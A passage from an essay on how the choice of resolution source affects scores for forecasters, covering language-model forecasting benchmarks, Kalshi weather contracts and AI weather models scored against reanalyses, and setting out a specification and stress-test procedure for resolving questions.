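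Settlement errors probably don't explain Nel's main result, which is that all five models he tested were overconfident. The models were wrong on 15 to 32% of the answers they gave with more than 90% confidence. If the market recorded the wrong outcome for 2% of questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's 95% forecasts would appear to fail 6.8% of the time instead of 5%. Settlement errors matter more for the finding that only one model beat a forecaster who always gives the overall share of yes outcomes, because that model's skill was just 0.057.

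In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six language models trade on Kalshi with $10,000 each from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their capital. The paper says that live exchanges provide "objective ground truth that cannot be gamed or overfitted".

Five of the 29 available contract series were about the weather, but weather contracts made up 71 to 97% of each model's settled positions. This is probably partly because daily temperature contracts settle every day, while a contract on an award or an election settles once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the Kalshi part worked largely as a weather-forecasting benchmark. Between 15.8 and 53.3% of each model's settled weather positions made money.

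For daily highs, the benchmark therefore tested forecasts of the Weather Service's climate report, which still settled those contracts at the time. A model could forecast the weather correctly and still lose money if it followed the afternoon's temperatures on the time-series viewer, which shows 87 °F as 88. The paper does not separate out such losses. A low win rate could come from poor weather forecasts, a misread source, or buying unlikely brackets, which is not a mistake if the price is low enough.

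The 700 settled positions are also weaker evidence than 700 independent bets would be. The models bet on the same few series over 57 days, so one odd reading could affect several positions at once. On 11 February the leading model lost 9% of its account in a few hours when several correlated positions settled against it. Returns also depend on more than outcomes, because the models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement.

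### When a language model looks up the answer

Many interesting questions have no data series or market behind them, and resolving them by hand is slow. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found that a person took 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI help. At that rate, their 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours, so they used language models to resolve them in January 2026. Other language models had written the questions in autumn 2025.

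Three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with a different prompt, looked up the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then chose the answer. It overruled the Gemini majority in about a quarter of those cases.

To measure the error rate, an experienced forecaster settled a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found four mistakes. Two were wrong answers, one in each direction, and two were questions that should have had no answer. Bosse and colleagues report an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 9.8%. Their estimate is above 4% because they initially assumed that every error rate was equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one error and one correct answer to the sample, giving 5/102.

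Three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, and the system caught one of them. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one question. The other two each named a source that never published the figure. At the same rate, the full set would contain about 45 questions with no valid answer, but the system annulled only five. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question allowed the snippet's source.

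In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) generated 2,621 questions from news articles, resolved them with an AI search service and found a similar error rate, below 5%, in their own tests.

The flip formula from the section on observation error, d² + ε(1 − 2d), gives the expected score of a forecast at distance d from the true outcome when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. This example uses ε = 2%, the rate of wrong yes-or-no answers in the sample that the forecaster checked. Forecaster A always gives the true outcome a 90% probability, and forecaster B always gives it 80%.

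| | A (d = 0.1) | B (d = 0.2) | Skill of A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | 0.010 | 0.040 | 75% |
| 2% of outcomes wrong | 0.026 | 0.052 | 50% |

Today's language models are less accurate than A and B, so random flips matter less for them. In Bosse and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 had 0.149. Flips at rate ε narrow the gap between two forecasters' scores by 2ε times the difference in their forecasts' average distances from the outcome. If those distances differ by 0.05, a 2% flip rate narrows the gap by 0.002, too little to close the 0.015 gap between these two models.

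Systematic errors are a bigger worry than random ones. The Gemini agents did badly on questions whose answers were in databases that web searches don't reach. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The agents found no news of it and got the answer wrong. When agents miss an obscure event that did happen, they resolve the question as no instead of yes, which favours forecasters who give low probabilities to obscure events.

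Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster in the study and the main resolver. If it has the same tendency in both roles, such as treating a lack of reports as a no, its forecasting score benefits from its mistakes as a resolver, just as an AI weather model's score benefits from errors in the analysis it was trained on. The study did not test for this, but its human check found only one missed yes in 100 questions, which is evidence against a large effect.

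Scores that don't depend on outcomes would avoid resolution errors. Paleka and colleagues test whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. For example, nobody should give both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. More consistent models also had better Brier scores, with correlations above 0.9 for some checks. But a forecaster with no knowledge can pass the check on a statement and its opposite by always giving each 50%. When the researchers built a system that corrected its own inconsistencies, it improved on the checks it had optimised for but did not forecast better.

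### Discarding the awkward questions

Evaluators often drop questions that are hard to settle. According to Bosse and colleagues, the forecasting platform Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) wrote 292 candidate questions with the help of language models, discarded 31 and left seven unresolved. Their benchmark, FABENCH, was released in October and contains 287 questions, including 33 from Polymarket. It asks models to forecast as of 1 July 2026, using only material from before that date.

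Disputes cluster near thresholds, where sources are most likely to disagree about the answer, so dropping disputed questions changes what the score measures. Dropping questions at random would only make the score less precise.

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster expects a temperature 0.5 K above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1 K, and so gives a 69% chance of exceeding it. The evaluator then discards every day on which the temperature came within 0.5 K of the threshold, because the providers disagree on many of them. This removes about a third of the days, and the temperature exceeds the threshold on 76% of the rest. The 69% forecast therefore looks underconfident, and a forecast of 76% gets the best expected score. The Brier score is still proper for the remaining questions, but nobody knew beforehand which questions would remain.

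Discarding can also reverse a ranking. Say 80 of 100 questions have clear answers and 20 are close calls that could go either way. Forecaster A always gives 90% to one side. It is right on all the clear questions and on half of the close ones. Forecaster B gives 80% to the right side on the clear questions and 50% on the close ones. The Brier scores are:

| Questions | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 clear questions | 0.010 | 0.040 |
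| 20 close questions | 0.410 | 0.250 |
| All 100 | 0.090 | 0.082 |

B is better on the full set because its forecasts are less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If the evaluator drops the close questions, A looks four times as accurate as B.

Keeping only questions that have settled by a certain date is a less obvious form of discarding. FABENCH includes questions with deadlines up to 184 days after 1 July, but only if they had settled within 78 days, by mid-September. A question about whether something will happen by the end of December can settle that early if the event happens, but otherwise it usually stays open until the deadline. Suppose there are 100 such questions, and 50 of the events happen by December, 20 of them by September. The benchmark would then contain only those 20 questions, all with the answer yes. This selection would favour a model that leans towards yes.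 It may be one reason why 62% of FABENCH's outcomes are yes, although its earnings and price thresholds could also contribute.

When a source stops publishing, the evaluator has little choice but to drop the question, and the dropped questions may not be a random sample. For example, a government shutdown removes official US statistics for one period, which may have been unusually hard to forecast.

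### Do the rivals forecast the same quantity?

Comparisons between markets and other forecasters assume that both predict the same thing. Crosier compared Kalshi's prices for daily highs in seven US cities with six public forecasts, using 7,590 city-days up to August 2026. The contracts settled on the highest temperature of the whole calendar day, as given in a named station's climate report. None of the six public forecasts was made for exactly that figure.

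Three of the six forecasts predict the daytime maximum: the Weather Service's National Blend of Models (NBM), its official forecast, and an older statistical product called GFS MOS. On 4.6% of days, the day's high occurred outside the daytime window, for instance just after midnight before a cold front arrived. The other three (an hourly station forecast called LAMP, the American HRRR model and ECMWF's model) publish no daily high, so Crosier took the highest of their hourly values.

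Taking the highest hourly forecast as the day's high gives values that are too low on average, for three reasons. First, the real peak often falls between two full hours. Second, a model forecasts the temperature for a grid cell rather than for the station. Third, uncertainty about when the peak will come lowers the highest forecast. Suppose the temperature will be 80 °F at one hour and 84 °F at the next, or the reverse, with equal chances. The best forecast for each hour is 82 °F, but the actual high will be 84 °F. Crosier found that ECMWF's highs were 1 to 5 °F too low, depending on the city, and that those of the other two models were up to about 2 °F too low.

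He dealt with both problems. He filled in the missing night hours with LAMP's forecasts and, on the day itself, with temperatures already observed. For the three forecasts built from hourly values, he subtracted the average error at each station over the previous 365 days. At the end of the first hour of trading, on the day before, the root mean squared errors were:

| Forecast | Adjustment | Error (°F) |
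|---|---|---|
| Kalshi market | None | 2.44 |
| NBM | Night hours added | 2.70 |
| Official forecast | Night hours added | 2.83 |
| LAMP | Bias removed | 2.83 |
| GFS MOS | Night hours added | 3.17 |
| ECMWF | Bias removed | 3.31 |
| HRRR | Bias removed | 3.32 |

The market's error was about 10% lower than that of the NBM, the best single forecast. This figure depends heavily on the adjustments. If the overnight high was 5 °F above the daytime maximum on the 4.6% of days when it counted, leaving out the extra night hours would add about 1.15 °F² to the NBM's mean squared error, while the market's lead is 1.34 °F². Crosier repeated the comparison without those days, and the results did not change.

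The NBM still received no bias correction, because it publishes its own maximum temperature. A constant bias of 1.2 °F at the settlement stations would account for the market's entire lead, and a bias of 0.6 °F would account for about a quarter of it. The NBM is calibrated to observations, so a bias of 1.2 °F across all seven cities is unlikely, but smaller ones are plausible.

A fairer comparison is with a weighted combination of all six forecasts, which Crosier refitted every day to each city's past settlements. This removes any constant offset from the settlement station and averages out some of the six products' errors. The market's lead over this combination was about 3%, so some of the 10% lead comes from combining forecasts and correcting them for the station, which anyone with the archives could do. The 3% lead is better evidence that traders know something more, though by the last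 comparison, on the morning of the day itself, it was significant only at the 10% level. According to Crosier, Patrick Brown's working paper on the exchange ForecastEx has the same pattern, with a clear lead over each forecast and a much smaller one over a bias-corrected combination.

FABENCH has a similar problem in its comparison with Polymarket prices. On the 54 questions for which Wang and colleagues found a market price, the best language-model agents scored slightly better than the market. But 21 of these questions were written for the benchmark and then matched to a contract on the same event. Only two of the 21 had the same resolution rule as the contract. The other 19 used a different resolution source or treated postponements differently, so a trader who priced the contract perfectly could still get a bad score on the benchmark's version.

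Changing the recorded outcome of one question changes the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on that question by twice the difference between their probabilities. Suppose the market said 90% and a model said 60%, and the contract resolved yes but the benchmark recorded a no. Over 54 questions, this moves the average Brier score difference by 2 × 0.3 / 54 = 0.011 in the model's favour. FABENCH reports the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). At a typical index of about 58, a change of 0.011 in the Brier score is worth 1.3 points. The six leading models were between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 above it. It is unknown how often the two resolution rules gave different answers, but a few cases would be enough to change the order.

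### First releases and later vintages

Many official figures, like the growth estimates mentioned earlier, change after publication. Economists call each version a vintage. A revision can reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question.

One FABENCH question asks whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of 13 August resolved the question. Wang and colleagues saved the source's address, a quotation and the calculation for each outcome of this kind, so later revisions cannot change the answer. ForecastBench instead settles data-set questions with the latest available values, so a model's score can change long after the forecast.

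Suppose first estimates typically land 0.3 percentage points from the threshold, on either side, and later revisions typically move them by 0.2 points. If these distances and revisions are Gaussian and independent, revisions change the answers to 19% of questions, nearly ten times the automated resolver's error rate. At a flip rate of 19%, forecaster A from the first table would score 0.162 and forecaster B 0.154, putting B ahead even though it is less accurate. The real effect is smaller, because revisions mostly flip close calls, and a sensible forecaster is less confident about those.

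The right vintage depends on the purpose. The later figure is usually based on more data, so it suits a user who wants to know how the economy actually did. The first release suits someone who trades on the day of publication, and it is the only one that gives a final answer quickly.

Conflict data also change when the producer finds new sources. ACLED's *Update Log* describes regular additions and corrections. In late 2024, for example, ACLED added new military sources for Ukraine and expanded its coverage of Myanmar back to 2018. On 16 September 2024, it began to include reports from a partner organisation in Côte d'Ivoire and added the partner's data back to January 2021.

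Suppose a question posed in July 2024 is whether a country will have at least 10% more violent events in October than in July. The record shows 100 events in July. In September, a new data partner starts adding 20 events a month and also adds 20 to July's count, while the actual level of violence stays the same. If the evaluator compares October's 120 events with the 100 that forecasters saw in July, the answer is yes. If the evaluator takes both months from the updated data, both counts are 120 and the answer is no. If the partner had supplied no reports for earlier months, the answer would be yes with either method. A forecaster could hardly have predicted any of this from news about the conflict.

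Some question writers limit the problem by saying when they will read the data. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, a question about the number of deaths ACLED records in the Asia-Pacific region in 2026 sets 12 January 2027 as the earliest reading date. The last week it covers ends on 1 January, so late reports have at least 11 days to arrive. A question by the user Ryan-C about deaths in the United States over the same period sets the earliest date at 19 January. Neither question sets a latest date, so a reading in June could include months of further corrections.

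### Predicting the source or predicting the event

Some questions are explicitly about what a source will publish. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, one of ForecastBench's sources, asked what the global temperature anomaly for June 2026 would be according to NASA's analysis, and whether China's second-quarter growth would reach 5.0% according to the country's statistics bureau. *Futurex Online*, a set of live questions for AI agents, includes a question about which category NOAA's one-month temperature outlook for September 2026 will assign to New Mexico. Because that outlook is itself a forecast, an agent can answer correctly even if September turns out quite differently.

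A forecaster who does well on such questions may know a lot about the economy or the weather, or may know the habits of the office that publishes the figure. Whether the second kind of knowledge counts as skill depends on what the score is for. Suppose a source gives the wrong answer to 10% of questions. One forecaster predicts the source perfectly, mistakes included, and another predicts the events perfectly. The first has a Brier score of 0 against the source and 0.10 against the truth, and the second has the reverse. Relative to a forecaster who always says 50%, a score of 0 is a skill of 100% and a score of 0.10 is a skill of 60%.

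The case for counting knowledge of the source as forecasting skill is strongest when the question names the source and the user's interests depend on it. A trader in a temperature market is paid according to the published high, and a company whose contract refers to official inflation pays according to the official figure. A forecaster who ignores how the weather office rounds, when its day begins or how it treats missing readings gives a worse answer to the question asked.

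The argument against this is that evaluators usually treat scores on such questions as evidence that a model can forecast events. A grid operator who reads "better at predicting temperature" wants to know how hot the city will be. A habit learned from one source may be useless with another, and it can stop working even with the same source, as it would have for a model trained on climate reports when Kalshi changed its provider. The objection is stronger for AI weather models that imitate ERA5, because their stated target was the weather and ERA5 was only a stand-in for it.

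The kind of pattern a forecaster uses to predict the source also matters. A rounding rule is public and stable, so anyone can learn it. First estimates of growth may tend to be too low, but the statistics office may correct that bias. Predicting a broken sensor's readings requires knowledge of the sensor, and someone who plans to heat a thermometer with a hairdryer can predict its reading without understanding the weather. Any of these would improve a forecaster's score against the source, and the score alone doesn't show which one was responsible.

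## Choosing, documenting and stress-testing a resolution source

Weather services have exchanged forecast scores under common rules for many years, and those rules are a good starting point for choosing a resolution source. In its *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System*, WMO (2023) requires each forecasting centre to score most of its upper-air forecasts twice, once against the centre's own analysis on a common 1.5° grid and once against radiosondes, which are instruments carried by weather balloons. All centres use the same list of radiosonde stations, which a lead centre updates every year.

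For temperature, wind and rain near the ground, centres score only against weather stations. They take the nearest point of the model grid, adjust temperature by 0.0065 K per metre of height difference, and leave out stations with less than 90% of their data. There is no common list. Each centre chooses its own stations but has to submit its scores station by station, so that anyone comparing centres can use only the stations they share. This gets harder as more centres take part. If each picked 8,000 of 10,000 stations at random, three centres would share about 5,100 stations and ten would share about 1,100. (Real lists probably overlap more, since centres tend to drop the same unreliable stations.)

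The ranking of forecasters can change depending on whether they are scored against analyses or instruments. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, compare wind forecasts for the tropics about 1.5 km above the ground. When each centre is scored against its own analysis, ECMWF does not rank first for forecasts two days ahead. When the centres are scored against radiosondes, ECMWF has the smallest overall error. Haiden and colleagues explain that smoother analyses and forecasts can reduce the root mean squared error, and that smoothness helps less when instruments are the reference.

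WMO recommends that centres discard radiosonde values that their own analysis system rejected. This favours each centre's own model, just as screening stations with ERA5 favours models trained on ERA5. Centres have not all applied WMO's rules in the same way. ECMWF (2011) described a review in which some centres had used an outdated radiosonde list, quality control had shortened the list in different ways, and centres had interpolated their analyses to the common grid by different methods. WMO now prescribes the interpolation method, but asks centres to document their quality control only "whenever possible". ECMWF, the lead centre for these comparisons, publishes the score formulas, the station lists and the climatology.

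For seasonal forecasts, the WMO requires centres to score the forecast and the climatology baseline against the same analysis. Some WeatherBench 2 percentages would not meet that standard because they divide an AI model's error against ERA5 by the IFS's error against HRES-fc0.

### What the 2025 workshops advised

In October 2025 Environment and Climate Change Canada hosted a workshop in Montreal to inform a revision of the WMO rules, following two earlier meetings at the University of Reading. More than 200 experts took part, according to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025). They pointed out that many AI systems train on the scores that evaluators later use, so the choice of score shapes the forecasts. Some scores produce overly smooth fields, and others produce forecasts with too much rain. The plan that followed calls for a shared global data set,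 no overlap between training and test data, and more verification in Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions.

In the WP-MIP comparison, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues score each forecast separately against the analyses of five centres, weight the analyses equally, and resample the results 1,000 times. Their 95% intervals therefore include the disagreement between references. Equal weighting does not make this set of references neutral, because five of the six AI models in the archive were trained on ERA5, and four of those were trained further on ECMWF's analyses, which are also one of the five references.

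Bröcker and colleagues warn that although a standard data set makes comparisons fairer, developers may start to overfit to it, and nobody yet knows how to get the benefit without the risk. A fixed test period also becomes less useful once models train on it. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect future AI models to train on 2024, the year that WP-MIP uses for testing.

### Five criteria and how they conflict

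A good source records the quantity that the forecasters predict, at the same place, height and time. It is independent of the competitors, or at least equally related to each of them. Someone has measured its error against better instruments. Its method stays the same throughout the test, and nobody with a stake in the outcome can easily change its values.

A resolution source can match the forecast quantity well but lack independence from the forecaster. This happens with wind at 100 metres, roughly the hub height of a wind turbine. Lee's *Comparison of AI Weather Predictions and Traditional Numerical Weather Predictions* found that ECMWF's AIFS did better than three physics-based models when scored against ERA5's 100-metre wind. This did not surprise Lee, because the AIFS had trained on ERA5. Lee would have preferred measurements, but they are scarce at that height, so he advised adding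 other analyses.

An evaluator could instead scale up readings from ordinary 10-metre masts, which are plentiful, but the heights would no longer match. By a common rule of thumb, wind speed grows with the one-seventh power of height, so 5 metres per second at 10 metres becomes 6.9 at 100 metres. On a clear night the exponent can be nearer 0.3, which gives 10.0. For this question, Ramon Gamon's tall towers would be the best check, though they cover few places.

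Thermometers are plentiful and measure the near-surface temperature most users want to know, but their readings have become less independent of the forecasts. Haiden and colleagues report that since November 2024, ECMWF has fed station temperatures, day and night, into the main analysis from which its forecasts start. ECMWF also notes that the temperature field used to train the AIFS draws on station readings.

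Wahl's method can measure part of this dependence by splitting the variation in station readings into a part that both a reanalysis and a forecast explain, and parts that only one of them explains. Suppose ERA5 explains 90% of the variation, a forecast explains 85%, and the two together explain 91%. Then both explain the same 84 points, ERA5 alone explains 6, and the forecast alone explains 1. If the forecast came from a model trained on ERA5 and its separate share were much larger than this, that would be a reason to check whether data from the test stations had reached the model by another route.

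Keeping a resolution source consistent over time can conflict with keeping it accurate. Upgrades improve ECMWF's operational analysis, but they change the reference and the physics-based forecast on the same day. Haiden and colleagues observe that the lead of AI models over physics-based ones tends to shrink unless developers retrain them on recent analyses. The physics-based forecasts may be improving, or the analysis may be moving away from the one the AI models learned to imitate. Scores against the operational analysis cannot separate these explanations. ERA5 stays the same but is older and coarser. ECMWF partly addresses the problem by also scoring forecasts from ERA5's frozen system, which helps to separate changes in its models from differences in how hard each year was to forecast.

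A long record sometimes measures something other than what the user needs. After an ECMWF upgrade in 2021, forecasts of total cloud cover had larger errors when scored against station reports, but satellite measurements showed that forecasts of sunlight had improved, because changes in cloud cover and cloud thickness partly offset each other. The satellite is the better reference for a solar power company.

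Protection against tampering also has drawbacks. If someone heats one of five nearby stations, the median reading barely changes, while a contract that depends on a single thermometer can pay out on the false reading. But the median is not the temperature at any particular place, so a question resolved by it is no longer about the airport. A provider that blends readings from many stations offers similar protection, but outsiders cannot check the result unless the provider publishes its method and inputs.

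No source does well on every criterion, so the choice has to depend on the purpose. For a contract, or a benchmark built on contracts, matching the settlement rule matters most, because forecasters are predicting how the contract will settle. For ranking AI weather models against physics-based ones, the source's independence from the models matters most, because the two kinds of model have very different links to the usual references.

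### A full specification for one question

The question "Will it reach 85 °F in New York on 8 June 2027?" leaves about ten decisions open. The specification below settles them in advance.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Station | The National Weather Service's automatic station in Central Park (KNYC). If the station moves before 8 June, the question is void. |
| Variable | The day's maximum air temperature in the Weather Service's daily climate report |
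| Averaging | The highest five-minute average, as the station computes it |
| Day boundary | Midnight to midnight in Eastern Standard Time, which is 1:00 a.m. on 8 June to 12:59 a.m. on 9 June on New York clocks |
| Units and rounding | Whole degrees Fahrenheit as printed, with no conversion through Celsius. The answer is yes at 85 or above. |
| Report version | The latest climate report for 8 June issued after the day has ended, not a preliminary one from that afternoon |
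| Revision cut-off | Noon on 10 June, New York time. The evaluator saves a copy of the report then and logs later corrections without changing the answer. |
| Fallback source | If there is no report by the cut-off, the 24-hour maximum in the station's midnight aviation report, converted from tenths of a degree Celsius to the nearest whole degree Fahrenheit. If that is missing too, the question is void. |
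| Corrupted reading | The evaluator sets readings aside if the Weather Service declares them faulty by the cut-off, or if all three of these hold: the temperature rose by at least 6 °F within 15 minutes; LaGuardia, Kennedy and Newark airports rose by less than 2 °F in that time; and the station recorded no gust above 30 mph. |
| After a corrupted reading | The evaluator takes the highest hourly aviation reading from the rest of the day, leaving out the two hours after the jump. The answer is yes at 85 or above, void at 84 and no below that. |

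Hourly readings can only understate the high, so a reading of 85 °F settles the question, but 84 °F does not. If the hourly readings miss the high by two degrees or more, the question could still wrongly resolve no. The gust condition helps avoid discarding readings from a heat burst, a rare event in which sinking air from a dying thunderstorm warms and dries one place within minutes. Strong gusts usually accompany a heat burst, but heating a sensor produces none. The April 2026 jump in Paris, 9 °F in 12 minutes, would have met the first condition.

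If weather models are among the competitors, the specification also has to define how to convert a grid value into a station forecast. WMO's rules (nearest grid point and a fixed height correction) would work, provided everyone uses the same station height. ECMWF compared how several centres monitored the same stations and found differences in quality control, station height and other details. A 50-metre height error shifts the corrected forecast by 0.33 K, or 0.6 °F, enough to change many answers near the threshold.

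Every forecaster, including language models, should receive the complete specification. If a model sees only the short question, it might answer wrongly because it misunderstood the station or the day boundary, not because it forecast poorly.

### A stress test, step by step

The specification sets the official answer, and the stress test then measures how much the scores depend on that answer. Steps 1 and 2 come before anyone sees a score.

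1. Freeze the forecasts, the list of cases and the main source. WP-MIP does this by accepting new forecasts but never changing old ones. Void and disputed questions stay on the list with a label, because dropping the close calls can reverse a ranking.

2. List the plausible alternatives with a reason for each. For the New York question, these could be the hourly aviation reports, The Weather Company's figure and the climate report as it stands in the archive a year later. For a weather benchmark, they could be two other centres' analyses and a set of stations. The list should leave out sources with a known fault, such as the time-series viewer with its Celsius rounding.

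3. Rescore every forecast against each alternative, and count the changed outcomes in both directions. The difference between two totals is not enough. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 2,971 wind records for 2022 in ERA5 and 5,838 in HRES-fc0. If HRES-fc0 includes all of ERA5's records, 2,867 outcomes differ between the two. If it includes none of them, 8,809 do.

4. Count the pairs of forecasters that change places. The RealBench temperature results for one day ahead cover seven models, which makes 21 pairs. Between ERA5 and the stations, five pairs reverse. The models in those pairs differ by at most 0.02 K against ERA5, so the test shows which part of the ranking is fragile. Two other pairs are tied against ERA5 because the results have only two decimals. WMO asks for at least four significant digits, which would avoid most such ties.

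5. Shift the values near each threshold by the known error. Suppose the high was 84 °F on 12 of 100 days and 85 °F on 11. Raising all readings by one degree turns 12 noes into yeses, and lowering them turns 11 yeses into noes. If forecaster A gave probabilities 0.1 higher than forecaster B on the 84 °F days, the upward shift improves A's mean Brier score relative to B's by 2 × 0.1 × 12/100 = 0.024. A lead smaller than that depends on the thermometer being right to within a degree. For temperature errors, the evaluator can add random noise of the known size and extrapolate backwards, a method called simulation extrapolation. If the mean squared error is 1.5 K² against the reference and 2.0 K² after adding noise with a variance of 0.5 K², the estimate without noise is 1.0 K².

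6. Leave out stations one at a time, then whole regions. Suppose model A has an error 0.95 K² lower than model B's at one station and 0.05 K² higher at nine others. A leads by 0.05 K² on average over the ten, but without the one station B leads by 0.05 K².

7. Resample the days in blocks, because consecutive days are alike. WMO suggests three-day blocks and an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Longer blocks are safer when weather patterns persist. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, 0.25 over two days and so on, its standard error over a long test is 1.73 times what it would be for independent days. Three-day blocks give only about 1.35 times. Resampling stations as well shows whether the result would carry over to other places.

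8. Compute error-corrected scores if someone has measured the error rates, and repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible rates.

9. Read the individual cases that contribute most to the difference between the leading forecasters. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, points out that scores usually miss the invented but plausible features that some AI models produce, and that careful review of individual forecasts finds them. The same review can find a broken sensor or a question settled on the wrong day. The reviewer should not know which forecaster would gain from a correction.

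10. Report the range next to the main score, with the number of cases. For record heat three days ahead, the report on WeatherNext 2 would put its lead over the IFS ensemble against HRES-fc0 and stations next to its loss against ERA5.

An evaluator still has to draw a conclusion from the range of scores. Benjamin (2015) proposes that a new version of a weather model should improve the forecast in at least some conditions and do no harm in others, and that developers should test this across regions, seasons, times of day and observing systems. An evaluator could apply a similar rule to forecasters, calling A better than B only if A scores better against at least one plausible reference and does not score clearly worse against any other. By that rule, WeatherNext 2's advantage on record heat at three days would be unproven.

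### One source or several

An evaluator could also use the panel as the official reference, and not just as a test, mainly to reduce the influence of any one producer's errors. For measured quantities, the evaluator can average the sources. If five references each have an error variance of 0.5 K² and their errors are uncorrelated, the average has an error variance of 0.1 K². If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, which is possible for analyses that use the same satellites, it is 0.34 K². For yes-or-no questions, the evaluator can take a majority vote. If three independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. If three websites relay the same thermometer, a majority vote corrects one site's rounding mistake but not a false reading from the thermometer.

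A panel of sources makes the question harder to understand. Forecasters have to predict an average or a majority of sources, each with its own day boundary and rounding, and the rules have to cover what happens when one source stops publishing. A panel also takes more work to document, because every source needs as much detail as the Central Park table gives.

Publishing a separate score for each source avoids the averaging but makes selective reporting easier. If two forecasters were equally good and their results against five references were independent, any given forecaster would score higher on at least one reference 97% of the time. Real references are related, so the figure is lower, but forecasters may still be tempted to report selectively. Bröcker and colleagues note that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them, and that objective scores do not prevent this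 because the supplier can choose favourable variables and periods. They suggest independent reports on forecasting systems, similar to consumer tests.

A single source takes the least labour and is the clearest for forecasters, but its producer, and anyone who can reach its instruments, can influence every score. The producer can also change its method, or the organiser can change the source, as Kalshi did in August 2026. For most purposes, a single source for the official score and a panel for the stress test, both named in advance, work better. WP-MIP is a reasonable exception, because no centre's analysis is an obvious choice for judging the other centres.

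### When a reading is plainly wrong

Strict rules apply the published value whatever happened to the instrument. They are clear, they need no staff, and nobody can lobby for a different result. Their weakness is that a false reading counts, which rewards anyone who can cause one. Discretion lets a person reject a false reading, even if nobody foresaw its cause when writing the rules. But forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the weather, and the judge may have an interest in the outcome or face pressure from people who do.

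Using a judge's discretion takes the least time when the judge reviews only surprising outcomes, and this works well for rare events. Suppose 1,000 questions each have a 3% chance of yes, and the source gets 2% of true yeses and 2% of true nos wrong. It will record about 49 yeses, 19 of them false. Bosse and colleagues measured an average of 13 minutes a question. At that rate, checking the 49 yeses takes about 11 hours, compared with 217 hours for all 1,000 questions.

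But reviewing only surprising outcomes favours the consensus. The review misses unlikely events that were wrongly recorded as not having happened, and an overly suspicious judge will also reject some real surprises. Both errors lower the score of a forecaster who correctly predicted the unlikely event. Also checking a random sample of the expected outcomes would give an estimate of how many errors the review misses.

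The corruption rule in the Central Park table is a compromise. It gives the evaluator a written test and a procedure for readings that fail it, but it would miss a slow or gentle heating of the sensor, and anyone who reads the rule can keep their tampering just under its limits. Because a benchmark, unlike a market, pays no one, it can apply the strict rule for the official score and also publish the score without the suspect readings.

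### Correcting the score or reporting the range

An error-corrected score is easier to use than a range because it is a single number. It takes more work to produce, because someone has to measure the source's errors against better instruments, and few readers will be able to check the formula. The analyst also has to assume a size for the errors, and that choice can change the skill by several percentage points.

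A sensitivity report doesn't require an estimate of the truth, and readers can follow it without knowing statistics. But it may not identify a best forecaster, and the range of scores depends on which alternatives the evaluator included. The range can look alarmingly wide if some alternatives are weak, or reassuringly narrow if it comes from two closely related analyses. Naming the alternatives before scoring removes most of the evaluator's freedom to shape the range, but they can still leave a difficult source off the list.

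Correction is worthwhile when the error rates come from a separate set of good instruments and the source's errors are the same for every forecaster. ERA5 and HRES-fc0 meet neither condition for AI weather models, so the range is the safer result there. Either way, the evaluator should publish the uncorrected scores, the outcomes and the forecasts themselves. Van Velthoven and colleagues similarly ask for open archives of complete ensemble forecasts, so that other researchers can score them against further analyses and independent observations.
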